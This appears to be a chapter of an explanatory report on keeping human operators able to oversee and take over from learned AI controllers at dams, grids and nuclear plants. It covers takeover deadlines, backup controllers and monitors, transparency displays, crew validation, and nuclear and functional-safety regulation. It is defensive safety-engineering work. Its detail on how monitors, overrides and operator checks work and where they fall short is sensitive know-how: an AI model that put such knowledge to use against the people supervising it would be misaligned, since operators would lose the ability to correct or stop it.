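How long a system can wait for an operator depends on how fast the plant is approaching a limit and how long the remedy takes to work. An owner can calculate this time in advance, design the alarms and displays to fit it, and test in a simulator whether real crews respond in time.

### The time available for a takeover

Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, define the Last Time To Decide as the deadline minus the action's lead time. For an overloaded power line, the deadline is the moment it gets so hot that it disconnects automatically. An action that takes ten minutes to relieve the line must start at least ten minutes earlier.

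In the example reservoir, suppose the learned controller has shut the gates, the inflow is 200 cubic metres a second, and an alarm sounds when the water reaches 98.56 metres. As calculated earlier, the water rises by 0.72 metres an hour with the gates shut, and by another 0.72 metres during the two hours it takes to open them within the ramp limit. If the operator starts opening the gates one hour after the alarm, the level peaks at exactly 100 metres two hours later. The deadline is therefore three hours after the alarm and the lead time is two hours, so the operator has one hour to start opening the gates.

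With the gates shut, the water would take two hours to reach the crest, so an operator who watches only the gauge may think there is twice as much time as there is.

In that hour the operator has to notice the alarm, diagnose the problem, decide what to do and act. The times in the table are invented to illustrate the effect a poor alarm can have. An ambiguous alarm might read "level deviation" without giving a cause. The late alarm comes from a gauge that reads 0.2 metres low, so it sounds 17 minutes after it should.

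| Alarm | Delay | Noticing | Diagnosing | Deciding | Acting | Total | Peak level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and on time | 0 min | 5 min | 15 min | 10 min | 5 min | 35 min | 99.70 m |
| Clear but late | 17 min | 5 min | 15 min | 10 min | 5 min | 52 min | 99.90 m |
| Ambiguous | 0 min | 5 min | 40 min | 10 min | 5 min | 60 min | 100.00 m |
| Ambiguous and late | 17 min | 5 min | 40 min | 10 min | 5 min | 77 min | 100.20 m |

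Each minute of delay adds 1.2 centimetres to the peak water level. To keep the water from passing 100 metres in the last case, the operator would have to raise the outflow by about 139 an hour, which would break the ramp limit and endanger people downstream.

An average response time of 35 minutes also doesn't show that the dam is safe, because response times vary. Suppose half of responses take longer than 35 minutes and about one in six takes longer than 52. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for response times, about 9 percent of responses take more than an hour. The late alarm leaves only 43 minutes, and about 30 percent of responses take longer than that.

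A handover rule can limit the harm from a slow response. At the reservoir, the operator could take control of the gates at any time after the alarm. If nobody had opened them by the time the water reached 99.27 metres, the backup controller would do so. This is the switching level calculated earlier for a monitor that checks every minute. The rule must also cover an operator who has started opening the gates but is doing so too slowly. The display should show who or what has control and count down the minutes to the automatic takeover. Afterwards, the learned controller should regain control only when a person returns it, so that nobody has to guess which mode is active.

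### Showing what the automation is doing

Diagnosis takes the most time in the table, and better displays might shorten it. Automation transparency is the design principle that operators should be able to see what the automation is responsible for, what it is doing and why. Laitio, Savioja and Lappalainen, in *Exploring Automation Awareness in Nuclear Power Plant Control Rooms*, call the desired result automation awareness. An operator who has it perceives the automation's present status, understands what that status means for the plant, and can estimate what will come next. At the reservoir, a display could show which controller is controlling the gates, which gauge it is using, the gate openings it plans for the next hour, and the distance to the switching level.

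Some engineers use "transparent" in the opposite sense, for technology that works so smoothly that its users never notice it. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) apply this distinction to the Boeing 737 MAX in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*. A function called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots, and it contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. They cite e-mails between the developers and the regulator as evidence that the designers deliberately hid MCAS from the pilots.

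The best evidence for showing operators more of what automation is doing comes from three experiments with licensed crews in full-scope nuclear simulators, which Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) report in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*. In the first two, crews performed better when displays showed the activity of automation that acts on single components, such as interlocks, controllers and protections. In the third, software carried out the steps of operating procedures, and a display showing what it was doing did not produce the same benefit. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about extending the transparency principle to automation that works like an agent.

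They do not establish why the third result differed. One possible reason is that a message such as "interlock is holding this valve shut" gives the operator a fact about the plant to use immediately, while a display about an agent adds a second thing to supervise. The less encouraging result is probably more relevant to a learned controller that proposes gate openings, because such a controller is closer to the procedure software than to an interlock.

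Military researchers have tested a more ambitious scheme, Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency. Its displays add information in levels, from the agent's plan to its reasoning to its predictions. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the experiments and found the evidence for the scheme unconvincing. Performance sometimes improved as predicted but sometimes bore no relation to the levels. Most effects on workload were weak and not statistically significant, though one study found large effects on some components of workload. One study reported small gains in situation awareness and another found none. The experiments also put different information at the same level, which makes it hard to say what caused the effects.

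The effects on trust were sometimes convincing. Extra trust helps only if the agent deserves it, because an operator who trusts a faulty agent more is worse off. An explanation can create misplaced trust if it makes a wrong recommendation sound as reasonable as a right one. Reading explanations also takes time, an hour a day if the agent makes 20 recommendations and each explanation takes three minutes.

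Mussi and colleagues acknowledge little evidence on how AI transparency affects operators' response time, workload and awareness. They mention exploratory studies that favour "progressive disclosure", in which the screen shows a short reason first and the detail only on request. They also argue that simple explanations leave operators to trust the AI blindly, and that operators should instead be able to explore how it behaves when conditions change. Such exploration suits training or a quiet shift better than the hour after an alarm.

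### Confidence, counterfactuals and alternatives

A statement of confidence could help operators decide which recommendations to check. It is calibrated if, for example, nine out of ten recommendations marked "90 percent" are right. Checking every recommendation from the aid in the previous section takes about 83 hours over 50 days and finds one error. Suppose the software marks 2 percent of its recommendations as doubtful, and these include four-fifths of the wrong ones. An operator who checks only the doubtful ones spends about 100 minutes instead of 83 hours.

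But the software marks the fifth error as reliable, so the operator is least likely to check it. That error may also be the most dangerous. Software usually estimates its confidence from past data, and a neural network can assign high confidence to a wrong prediction about a flood unlike any in its records. During such a flood, the software could mark far fewer than four-fifths of its errors as doubtful.

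A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the recommendation. *Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility network infrastructures* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) includes such explanations in its research agenda. At the reservoir, suppose the gauge reads 99.46 metres and the software recommends an outflow of 100, the lowest that the hourly safety formula allows. A useful counterfactual would be that the lowest safe outflow would rise to 130 if the water were actually 0.2 metres higher. From this, the operator can see that the advice depends heavily on the gauge and that a second gauge is worth checking.

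However, the explanation comes from the same model as the recommendation. If the model has the wrong surface area for the lake, both will be wrong but consistent with each other. A counterfactual can point the operator to an independent measurement but can't replace it.

Software can also offer several actions instead of one, so the operator can compare them and is less likely to approve the first proposal out of habit. At the reservoir, the screen might show the peak level, the surge downstream and the lost electricity for each of three release plans. If each plan takes five minutes to assess, the operator spends 15 minutes of the hour on them. Three plans are no safer than one if they all rely on the same bad inflow forecast, so the operator also needs a way to enter a different forecast or propose their own plan.

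### Assistants for grid operators

Grid control rooms are a likely place to apply these ideas because operators already use simulation to compare actions. According to Mussi and colleagues, engineers explore remedies by hand and check them with simulation tools, but have little software that suggests what to try. Their paper draws on scenarios from the grid operators RTE and TenneT, the German and Swiss railways, and NAV Portugal, which manages air traffic.

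The proposed grid assistant watches for overloads, including those that would follow the loss of one more line. It recommends switching actions or changes in generation, and it learns from what the operators accept or reject. An open-source prototype, which the AI4REALNET project is developing further, has four panels:

- **Context:** a live map of the grid.
- **Timeline:** past events and time steps.
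- **Alerts:** present overloads and risks.
- **Recommendations:** possible actions, with figures for their effects.

The railway assistant would help dispatchers reschedule trains after a disruption. The air traffic assistant would propose when to split or merge the sectors that controllers supervise. In one mode, the air traffic assistant acts only after a supervisor consents, and in the most automated mode, the supervisor can only revise the plan afterwards.

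The paper sets requirements for both the assistant and the operator's job. An assistant should reduce the number of screens and tools operators have to watch. It should make its limits clear, tell operators when something has failed, and let them return to manual control. Designers should test it under extreme conditions and against cyberattacks and corrupted data. The tasks left to people should form a meaningful job. Mussi and colleagues suggest making the operator a "director" who gives instructions to one or more AI agents, because passive supervisors lose vigilance and skill.

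These requirements are sensible but mostly untested, since the paper is a perspective rather than an experiment. The railways have the strongest protection because their signalling works independently of the rescheduling software. However well operators and AI work together, a bad recommendation can delay trains but cannot put two of them on a collision course. A power grid has protection relays, but a bad switching action can still start a blackout.

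Mussi and colleagues also want the operator and the AI to keep learning from each other. An assistant that adapts to a crew may give more useful advice, but it may also learn the crew's bad habits. Each change to the assistant would make earlier test results out of date, so an owner could collect operators' feedback continuously, use it to build new versions, and install each version only after it passes its tests.

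### The nuclear design process

Nuclear regulators have the most detailed method for designing and testing a control room around its operators. The US version is the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711, 2012), which the regulator's staff use to review applications. It divides the work into twelve elements, beginning with managing the programme and studying the operating record of earlier designs, including interviews with the people who run them.

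The designers then list the functions that keep the plant safe, such as controlling the nuclear reaction, and allocate each to people, machines or both, aiming to use their strengths and avoid their limitations. Morrow and Hughes Green, human-factors specialists at the NRC, add in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear plants* (2026) that newer designs can also give a function to passive features, which work without power or commands. They point out that a design whose operators can only shut the reactor down creates different problems from one whose operators must step in when the automation reaches its limits.

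For each function that involves people, a task analysis sets out what they must perceive, decide and do. The results determine the number of staff, the displays and alarms, the procedures and the training. The actions that matter most for safety get special treatment throughout. At the example reservoir, one such action would be starting to open the gates within an hour of the alarm.

Before testing any crew, the designers check the interface in two ways. A plant can have thousands of displays and controls, too many to review, so the NRC lets applicants base both checks on a sample of operating conditions. In the first check, the designers compare the displays and controls for those conditions with the task analysis. A missing display counts as a discrepancy, and so does an unnecessary one, because clutter can hide what the operator needs. In the second, they compare the design with guidelines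 on matters such as alarms and screen layout. O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2026) updated the NRC's guidelines in *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*, which has sections on automation and on degraded controls and displays.

The last major test is integrated system validation, in which trained crews run realistic scenarios on the complete control room in a simulator. *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997) sets out the method. The test can reveal problems that the separate checks miss, such as two well-designed alarms that require the same operator's attention at once.

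### Crews, scenarios and pass marks

The NRC expects the validation team to be independent of the designers. The simulator has to match the real control room closely, including its noise, lighting and data delays. The crews should be representative of the plant's future operators. Applicants may not select crews for good performance or use members of the design organisation or people who took part in earlier evaluations. The tests cover the smallest permitted crew as well as the usual one.

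Test scenarios have to include normal operation, accidents, failed displays and faulty automation, as well as sudden jumps in workload after a quiet period. The NRC warns against favouring scenarios that are easy to run, follow the textbook or are expected to end well. Its example of a harder scenario is a broken tube in a steam generator while the radiation monitors that would reveal it have failed. The remaining signs are slight changes in pressure and level that could have other causes, so the crew has to diagnose the broken tube from its knowledge of the plant.

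The team measures the plant's condition, how well the crew performs its main tasks, how much effort it spends finding the right screens, its awareness of the situation, and its workload. The team records the actions the crew missed and the wrong ones it took. Before the test, the team must decide which measures determine a pass and which only help explain the result. The pass marks can come from four sources.

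| Basis of the pass mark | Example for the reservoir |
|---|---|
| Engineering requirement | The gates start to open within 60 minutes of the alarm |
| A benchmark system | Crews respond at least as fast as with the old control room |
| A norm from many earlier systems | The response time is within the usual range for similar dams |
| Expert judgement | Experienced operators rate the crew's diagnosis as sound |

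The NRC also expects the pass mark to include a margin, because performance may vary more in service than in the test. For a 60-minute requirement, an owner might set the pass mark at 45 minutes. If a crew fails, the applicant must resolve the problem, and generally repeat the kind of test that found it, before the design is accepted.

The weakness of the method is the small number of crews. *Novices as models of expert operators* explains that trained operators are hard to recruit for research, so the NRC used college students instead in some studies. A 2017 test at Idaho National Laboratory compared old turbine controls with new digital ones, using a single three-person crew. The crew started the turbine several minutes faster with the digital controls, but a result from one crew can't show how much others would gain.

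Even if eight crews all pass a scenario, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate in that scenario is 31 percent. Running more scenarios with the same crews helps less than it seems, because a crew that misunderstands a display may do so every time. Integrated system validation is good at finding design faults, but with so few crews it can't show that operators meet even the lowest safety integrity level. The simulator also leaves out some pressures, such as the NRC's example of conflicts between production and safety. At a dam, each early gate opening reduces the electricity the owner can generate.

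### What has to change for AI

The NRC's scenarios already include automation that fails, but a learned controller can fail while every screen looks normal. Validation therefore also needs scenarios in which the AI is wrong but plausible. At the reservoir, the software might estimate the inflow at 120 when it is really 200, and recommend with high confidence that the gates stay shut for another two hours. The crew could find the error because an inflow of 120 would raise the water by 0.43 metres an hour, and the gauge shows it rising by 0.72. The scenario tests whether the crew makes this comparison and starts to open the gates in time.

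A crew could pass a test of whether it catches the AI's errors by rejecting everything the AI suggests, which would make the AI useless. The test therefore also has to include scenarios in which the AI's advice is surprising but correct. Suppose a crew rejects nine out of ten wrong recommendations but also five out of ten right ones. It catches most of the AI's errors but doesn't gain much from its good advice, so the dam's owner may need a better display or no AI.

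The order and frequency of faults in the tests also matter. If the AI is wrong in half of the scenarios, the crew will soon expect errors. In service, the aid in the earlier example is wrong about once in 50 days, so automation bias has weeks to develop. The NRC asks applicants to train the test crews until their performance is stable. Stable performance shows that crews can use the interface, but not how carefully they will check it after a year. An owner could let crews use the AI in advisory mode for several months, then add a plausible AI error to a routine simulator session without warning them. Comparing these crews with newly trained ones would show whether long exposure had made them less careful.

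The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects a modification to be validated if it changes operators' tasks or workload, or may worsen their performance, but not if it is minor. A retrained AI controller may give different advice even though every screen looks the same. Operators who have learned when to doubt the old version may then doubt the new one at the wrong moments.

If eight crews of three each run ten two-hour scenarios, one full validation takes 480 operator-hours in the simulator, or 1,920 a year if the owner retrains the AI every three months and repeats the validation each time. The owner could instead run a fixed set of cases through the old and new versions, list where their advice differs, and call in crews only if a difference affects an important action or leaves operators less time to take it. At least some of the scenarios in which the AI makes plausible errors would have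 to be new, because the new version will make different mistakes.

### Practice without the AI

Operators can take over only if they still know how to run the plant. Morrow and Hughes Green recommend regular training, realistic simulation and practice with scenarios for critical manual actions that operators rarely perform. The NRC wants training to cover how the control system can degrade, how to recognise this, and how to move smoothly to a backup. At the reservoir, a crew could practise a takeover in the simulator every three months, sometimes with a misleading alarm or a dead screen. The crew could also run the real gates by hand for a shift in calm weather, with the ramp limiter still active.

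AI may soon be part of this training. On 6 October 2026, Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reported that GSE Solutions, which makes nuclear training simulators, will add tools from the AI company Nuclearn. Instructors could describe a scenario in ordinary language, and the software would create it. The software would also summarise trainees' performance, adapt quizzes to their results and explain the plant's physics during a session. Nuclearn also plans to use simulator data to build decision support for operators. These are the vendors' plans, and the announcement contains no test results.

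If scenarios are easier to write, crews could get more varied practice, including with rare combinations of faults. But a wrong explanation of the physics could teach every trainee the same mistake. If one company's AI writes the scenarios, grades the crews and later advises them in the control room, the training might also leave out the situations that the AI misunderstands. Instructors should therefore write some of the scenarios themselves and check the software's grading against their own.

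## Nuclear regulation of AI

A reactor's owner has to convince a regulator, as well as its own engineers, that the plant is safe with an AI component. The US, UK and Canadian regulators have published principles and reviewed their rules, but the rules are mostly designed for conventional software and human operators, so an applicant has to work out how the rules apply to a learned controller.

### Principles from three regulators

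The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the NRC set out shared principles in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). According to a disclaimer at the front, the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance. One regulator's approval of an AI system does not bind the other two.

The paper sorts AI uses by how much a failure would matter and how independently the AI acts. The examples in the first row are based on an example from the paper.

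| | AI assists a person | AI acts with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety** | Region 1: suggests which turbine maintenance to skip | Region 2: reschedules the maintenance itself |
| **Failure could significantly affect safety** | Region 3: helps to design or maintain a safety system | Region 4: runs control or protection algorithms |

Regions 3 and 4 differ in whether anyone has time to check the output before it takes effect. The language model that writes control-rod commands would be in region 3 if an operator tried each command in a simulator first, and in region 4 if its commands went straight to the rods.

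Some uses are hard to assign to a region. The temperature limits in Argonne's molten-salt reactor study are meant to prevent wear, which suggests region 2, but a cracked component could eventually affect safety. The paper similarly warns that if an AI cuts turbine maintenance too far, the turbine may trip more often, and each trip may force the reactor to shut down. Going from one shutdown a year to three would triple the number of times the protection system has to work.

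The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) say that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. This slightly overstates the problem, because statistical testing can give an upper bound. But demonstrating very low failure rates by testing takes far too long, so the regulators expect the surrounding system to provide the reliability.

A rough calculation shows how much the protection system helps. Suppose a learned controller runs a reactor for a year without forcing the protection system to act. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that the controller forces at most three shutdowns a year on average. If the protection system fails on one demand in 100,000, the two fail together at most three times in 100,000 years. The owner would need 100,000 years without a dangerous failure to show the same rate from the controller's record alone.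 The calculation works only if the protection system detects every dangerous state the controller can cause, and if no common cause can disable both.

The paper also suggests using conventional equipment to limit the AI's inputs and outputs. If every permitted output is safe, it doesn't matter why the AI chose it. But a series of individually harmless commands can be dangerous. Argonne's controller had a cap on how fast it could change its power target, but the target still began to oscillate. An applicant would have to analyse sequences of commands as well as single ones.

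The regulators want the simplest technology that will do the job, so that engineers can work out how it might fail. Sometimes this means not using AI. For some uses, they say, the consequences of failure may be so severe that an owner would find AI very hard to justify. They are more favourable to a robot that handles radioactive material inside a sealed glove box, because it would spare workers a radiation dose, although it might damage the box.

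### People, retraining and records

Reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits of conventional equipment, so they notice when a circuit malfunctions. They can't do this with a neural network, so the paper raises the questions of how an operator would know when to intervene, how control would change hands, and when the AI could resume control. It recommends that operators be trained to recognise AI failures and that owners keep enough qualified people in AI-assisted jobs. Unlike the NRC's control-room tests, it sets no pass marks for any of this.

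The paper also warns about outdated training data, errors introduced by retraining, and moving a model to a new place. For example, a camera system trained to spot fires in an auxiliary building may not work in a room full of safety equipment, where conditions differ.

The owner would keep the usual manuals, test procedures and user guides, and would also have to document how the AI can fail and whether its data are adequate. The regulators say that most AI systems have too many internal states for testing alone to give significant assurance, but they do not say how much other evidence would be enough.

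For a system with no standard of its own, such as an AI adviser in a control room, they would expect the owner to find the closest existing standards and list what these don't cover. The owner then has to deal with each gap, for instance by adding a conventional safeguard.

### Gaps in the US rules

The NRC began a similar exercise on its own rules in June 2023 and published the result in October 2024. The contractor, Southwest Research Institute, worked mainly from regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways of meeting a regulation. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it chose the guides because they are often more detailed than the regulations.

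According to the NRC, the assessment covered more than 500 guides and found the framework "generally sufficient" to accommodate AI. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025), a slide deck by an NRC senior data scientist, reports that the assessment also identified 71 guides with potential gaps, and lists eight categories of gap. The following categories bear most on control and operators. The examples are illustrations, not findings of the assessment.

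| Gap | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | A guide assumes that a person closes a valve, so it has no test for software that does so |
| Testing before and during start-up | The tests cover pumps and valves but omit the AI |
| Habitability during autonomous operation | A guide protects the air in a control room where nobody works |
| Periodic testing and monitoring | A yearly test comes too late for a model retrained every three months |
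| Software for critical applications | Reviewers expect to trace each requirement to lines of code |
| Training and human factors | Operators learn to work with equipment whose behaviour doesn't change |

The other two categories are special computations and radiation safety support. Training and human factors come under "miscellaneous", although the earlier evidence on supervision suggests they deserve more prominence.

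"Generally sufficient" means that the rules leave room for AI, but a broadly worded rule can do that without specifying what evidence an applicant needs. Dennis called the regulations "fairly flexible enough" in Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). By September 2025, he was also reporting that, without guidance, neither the applicant nor the reviewer can easily tell whether an application is complete.

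The institute recommended new guidance on data quality, testing that covers rare events, fail-safe design, and checking AI computations. It also recommended running a pilot programme and looking at what other federal agencies do. An NRC working group then considered nine ways to respond. It preferred new guidance documents, ranging from a desk guide for staff to a single regulatory guide for all uses of AI. Its least preferred options included writing a new regulation, relying on industry AI standards and changing nothing.

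The group proposed to begin with particular uses, and gave online monitoring and cybersecurity as examples. Guidance for a learned controller that moves equipment may therefore come later. The NRC held a public workshop on 15 September 2026 that covered its progress on regulatory and technical questions. (The agency's web page now calls AI "super intelligence", but it uses the term for ordinary projects such as sorting event reports.)

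### Plants that need no operator action

The NRC has changed what it expects of operators. Its new licensing rule, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*. Companies can still apply under the older Parts 50 and 52 instead.

Part 53 creates a category called the self-reliant-mitigation facility. The law firm Perkins Coie describes it as a plant that meets its safety criteria without relying on human action for credited event mitigation. An action is "credited" if the safety analysis depends on it to limit an accident. A reactor that cools itself by natural circulation after any shutdown might qualify, but one that needs an operator to open a valve within an hour would not.

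A self-reliant plant can use generally licensed operators, who do not apply to the NRC individually. Their employer trains and examines them under an NRC-approved programme and reports their names once a year. The NRC can still suspend an individual operator's licence. Other plants still need individually licensed operators.

A company can't make a plant self-reliant just by replacing its operators with a learned controller, even if the software took over their emergency tasks and the plant needed no human action. One member of the public asked the NRC to add "digital software/controls" to the features that can make a plant self-reliant. The NRC (2026) refused in its response to comments. It wants highly robust mechanisms, such as inherent features of the design or engineered protections against human error.

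### Load following and remote control

Part 53 also permits automatic load following in response to outside instructions. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes these provisions as new and exclusive to Part 53. Load following is the task that Argonne gave its learned controller.

The conditions appear in eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations. At least one of the following must be able to refuse a demand immediately if it could endanger safe operation:

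- an automatic protection system with tighter set points than those credited for protecting the reactor
- an automated control system
- a licensed operator

Normally, a licensed operator must monitor the plant whenever someone uses equipment other than the controls in a way that may affect the reactor's power. The rule waives this requirement during load following. Read literally, it allows an automated control system to be the only thing that can refuse a dangerous demand, though the plant must still follow its approved staffing plan. The provision does not specify whether a learned controller counts as an "automated control system".

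An applicant would be unwise to rely on that silence, given how Argonne's controller behaved near its temperature limit. A separate protection system would be easier to defend. Suppose the credited shutdown comes at 650 °C and the plant blocks further increases in demand at 640 °C, whatever the learned controller's output. If the temperature then rises another 6 °C before settling, the reactor keeps running, 4 °C below the shutdown point.

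Remote operation is also possible because the rule no longer limits certain operating and maintenance duties to the site, according to the NRC's *Part 53* page. In its response to comments, the NRC adds that an operator may hold a licence for comparable reactors in different places if the same company holds the reactors' licences. Part 53 also lets applicants propose their own staffing for NRC approval, whereas the older rules set a minimum number of licensed operators per shift.

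### What the rule leaves unsaid about AI

The general definitions in eCFR's *Part 53* (2026) do not define artificial intelligence or autonomous operation. They define defence in depth as two or more independent and redundant layers, with the plant not relying exclusively on any one of them. This would rule out a design whose safety depended on a learned controller alone.

The rule also lets a plant break a licence condition in an emergency if it must do so at once to protect the public, but a senior operator or a generally licensed operator has to approve first. On this wording, a learned controller can't decide by itself to exceed a licensed limit, even if it has correctly calculated that doing so is safer. Its designers would have to decide what it does while it waits for the operator's answer.

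Another change could make AI harder to license. Part 53 drops the single failure criterion, a long-standing requirement that safety systems must still work after any one component fails. The applicant instead evaluates the risk of the whole plant, often by combining the probabilities of different failures. But the three regulators say that nobody can calculate such a probability for an AI component. An applicant could avoid needing one by assuming that the controller always fails in the most harmful way and showing that the plant still meets its safety criteria.

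A second new rule, the NRC's *Proposed Part 57*, is more explicit. It would let applicants for very small reactors, and others with similarly low risks, include features that enable remote or autonomous operation. The NRC asked for comments on both by 15 June 2026, as Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* notes. Safety analysis under Part 57 could focus on the worst accident imaginable, according to Power Magazine. If even that accident would release little radiation, the quality of the control software matters less. The proposal is therefore weak evidence that the NRC would trust the same software in a large reactor.

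Power Magazine also reports that one licensed operator could oversee a fleet of reactors. Suppose each of five reactors needs the operator's attention 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. Two or more will then need it at once for about nine hours a year. But if all five run the same learned controller, one unfamiliar grid disturbance could cause them all to need attention at the same time.

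### Britain and the international bodies

ONR has explored AI through pre-application discussions. With the Environment Agency, it ran a pilot "regulatory sandbox" and published the results in 2023. The pilot examined two hypothetical uses, neither of which involved controlling a reactor. One was assessing the structural integrity of plant components, and the other was guiding a robot in a confined space. For a real application, the trilateral paper refers to ONR's general safety assessment principles, which date from 2014.

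Engineers in many countries also use standards from the IEC, which publishes IEC 61508. IEC 61513 covers nuclear control systems as a whole, and IEC 60880 covers software for the most important safety functions. A 2023 IEC technical report covers AI in nuclear instrumentation and control, but technical reports set no requirements. In 2024, CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC thought AI standards for the nuclear industry were unlikely to arrive soon. They recommended starting from existing standards but warned that these don't provide enough assurance for AI in high-consequence uses.

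The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs an innovation network with a working group on AI. According to Dennis, the group focuses on plants that already operate or should enter service within about five years. The group produces publications and webinars but cannot license plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is working with French and German organisations on language software for regulators. The American part of the project classifies reports of events at nuclear plants and leaves the judgement to experts.

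### AI-drafted safety documents

Some companies want to use language models to write nuclear licensing documents. Idaho National Laboratory and Microsoft announced such a tool in 2025. Its supporters argue that engineers spend months assembling existing text and data, and that software can do this faster while people check the result.

Heidy Khlaaf and Sofia Guerra, safety specialists who have written for the AI Now Institute, criticise the use of AI to draft nuclear licensing documents. They regard licensing as a process of finding out whether a plant is safe, and the documents as only a record of that process. An engineer who has to explain why a backup will work may discover that it won't, but may never consider the question when checking a fluent AI-written draft.

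At Taum Sauk, for example, if a tool had drafted a safety report from the plant's design documents, it could have described the two high-water probes without revealing that one was too high to prevent an overflow, because finding that out required measuring the wall.

Supporters of AI drafting can reply that people also copy old text without thinking, and that time saved on assembling documents could go into inspections. This is a fair argument for using AI to format tables or find references, but a weaker one for using it to write the safety argument, because automation bias affects reviewers as well as operators. If a 5,000-page draft has one wrong figure in every 100 pages and reviewers catch 95 percent of them, two or three remain, and they may be the most plausible ones.

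The regulators' scheme seems to put such drafting in region 3, since people can check the text but a missed error could be serious. An owner could measure how well reviewers check a draft by planting errors in it and counting how many they find. The owner should also ask which software the regulator uses. The NRC has funded research on language models that analyse regulatory documents, and if the applicant and the regulator relied on the same model, both could miss the same error.

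### What an applicant would have to show today

A company applying under Part 53 to build a molten-salt reactor with a learned load-following controller would do best to claim no safety credit for the controller. It would show that conventional protection keeps the reactor safe whatever the controller does, even if the controller freezes or oscillates its commands. The company would need a full physics simulation to show this, because Argonne's simpler model missed the instability.

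It would also need an independent way to refuse dangerous demands from the grid, and evidence of how often the controller triggers the protection system. That evidence could come from simulation, then shadow operation, then a limited trial. The NRC would also review the operators' role, since Part 53 requires human-factors work at every plant, even a self-reliant one. If operators are supposed to catch the controller's mistakes, the company should test crews with mistakes that look plausible.

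Retraining the controller is probably the most awkward part. Part 53 has a procedure for deciding whether a change to the plant described in the safety report needs a licence amendment, and a new version of the controller could fall under it. The training simulator would have to change too, because the rule requires prompt correction of simulator faults. A company that retrains every three months would have to repeat both steps each time, so it would do better to freeze the controller and update it rarely.

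An advisory version would be easier to license if operators have time and independent instruments to check its advice. A controller that performs a safety function itself would be much harder to license, because the applicant has no accepted way to calculate how often it fails. Dennis recommends early meetings and draft reports, which have helped in the NRC's dealings with AI applicants so far. For a learned controller, an early meeting could settle what evidence the NRC would accept, before the applicant spends years collecting it.

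## Standards and rules for dams, grids and industrial control

Outside the nuclear industry, an owner rarely needs one regulator's approval for a whole control system. The owner of a dam or grid has to piece together requirements from functional-safety standards, the European Union's AI law, cybersecurity advice and industry-specific rules. Most of these contain little about learned controllers, and some have no legal force.

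### AI in functional-safety standards

IEC 61508 sets a failure rate for each safety integrity level (SIL) and also rates software design techniques. It rates "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as "not recommended" for SIL 2, 3 and 4, and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. This entry concerns software that uses AI to respond to faults, so it doesn't help an engineer assess a neural network that moves a dam gate. Mariani (2023), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, noted that engineers had limited guidance on how to specify, design and verify AI that affects safety.

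The international standards bodies ISO and IEC responded with *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. It is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safeguards around AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. It grades each use by how directly the AI affects the safety function. The table simplifies the grades and applies them to the example reservoir.

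| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions | A network decides when to open the gates in a flood |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no decisions | A network checks the flood gauge for drift |
| B | Helps to develop the safety function, but doesn't run in it | A language model drafts the code of the backup rule |
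| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A learned controller sometimes triggers the override |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A network predicts electricity prices on a separate computer |

A second scale grades the technology by how well engineers can assure its safety. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II also needs other methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, nobody has yet identified suitable methods. The one-neuron gate rule could be Class I because a reviewer can check it by hand. A small network might be Class II if a reachability tool can prove that it stays within limits. The language model that positions control rods would probably be Class III.

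A larger learned controller could operate the reservoir's gates with the monitor, backup and ramp limiter described earlier. If these safeguards have their own gauge, computer and gate motor, the learned controller is outside the safety function, because the safeguards keep the water below the crest and limit the surge downstream. Level C is easier to defend than level D for this controller. It can't block the safeguards, which suggests D, but a bad controller triggers them more often, and they might fail on any of those occasions. If the owner removed the safeguards and relied on the controller to open the gates in time, the same software would be at level A1.

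The owner still has to decide how reliable the override must be. Suppose the owner can tolerate one overflow caused by the controller in 4,000 years. If the override never has to act during three years of trial operation, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one demand a year. The override can then fail on at most one demand in 4,000, a probability of 2.5e-4, which is in the SIL 3 band.

A SIL 2 override would be enough if the controller needed it only once in ten years. But showing this would take 30 years of trial operation, and retraining the controller would restart the 30 years. Building an override with a higher SIL is usually quicker than collecting that evidence.

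ISO and IEC are developing a three-part technical specification, TS 22440, with requirements in Part 1, guidance in Part 2 and examples in Part 3. The series, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, keeps the technical report's title and, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, its three kinds of use. Voting and comment on a committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. Once published, the specification could give a dam owner requirements to write into a vendor contract, but compliance would be voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract required it.

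### What the EU AI Act counts as a safety component

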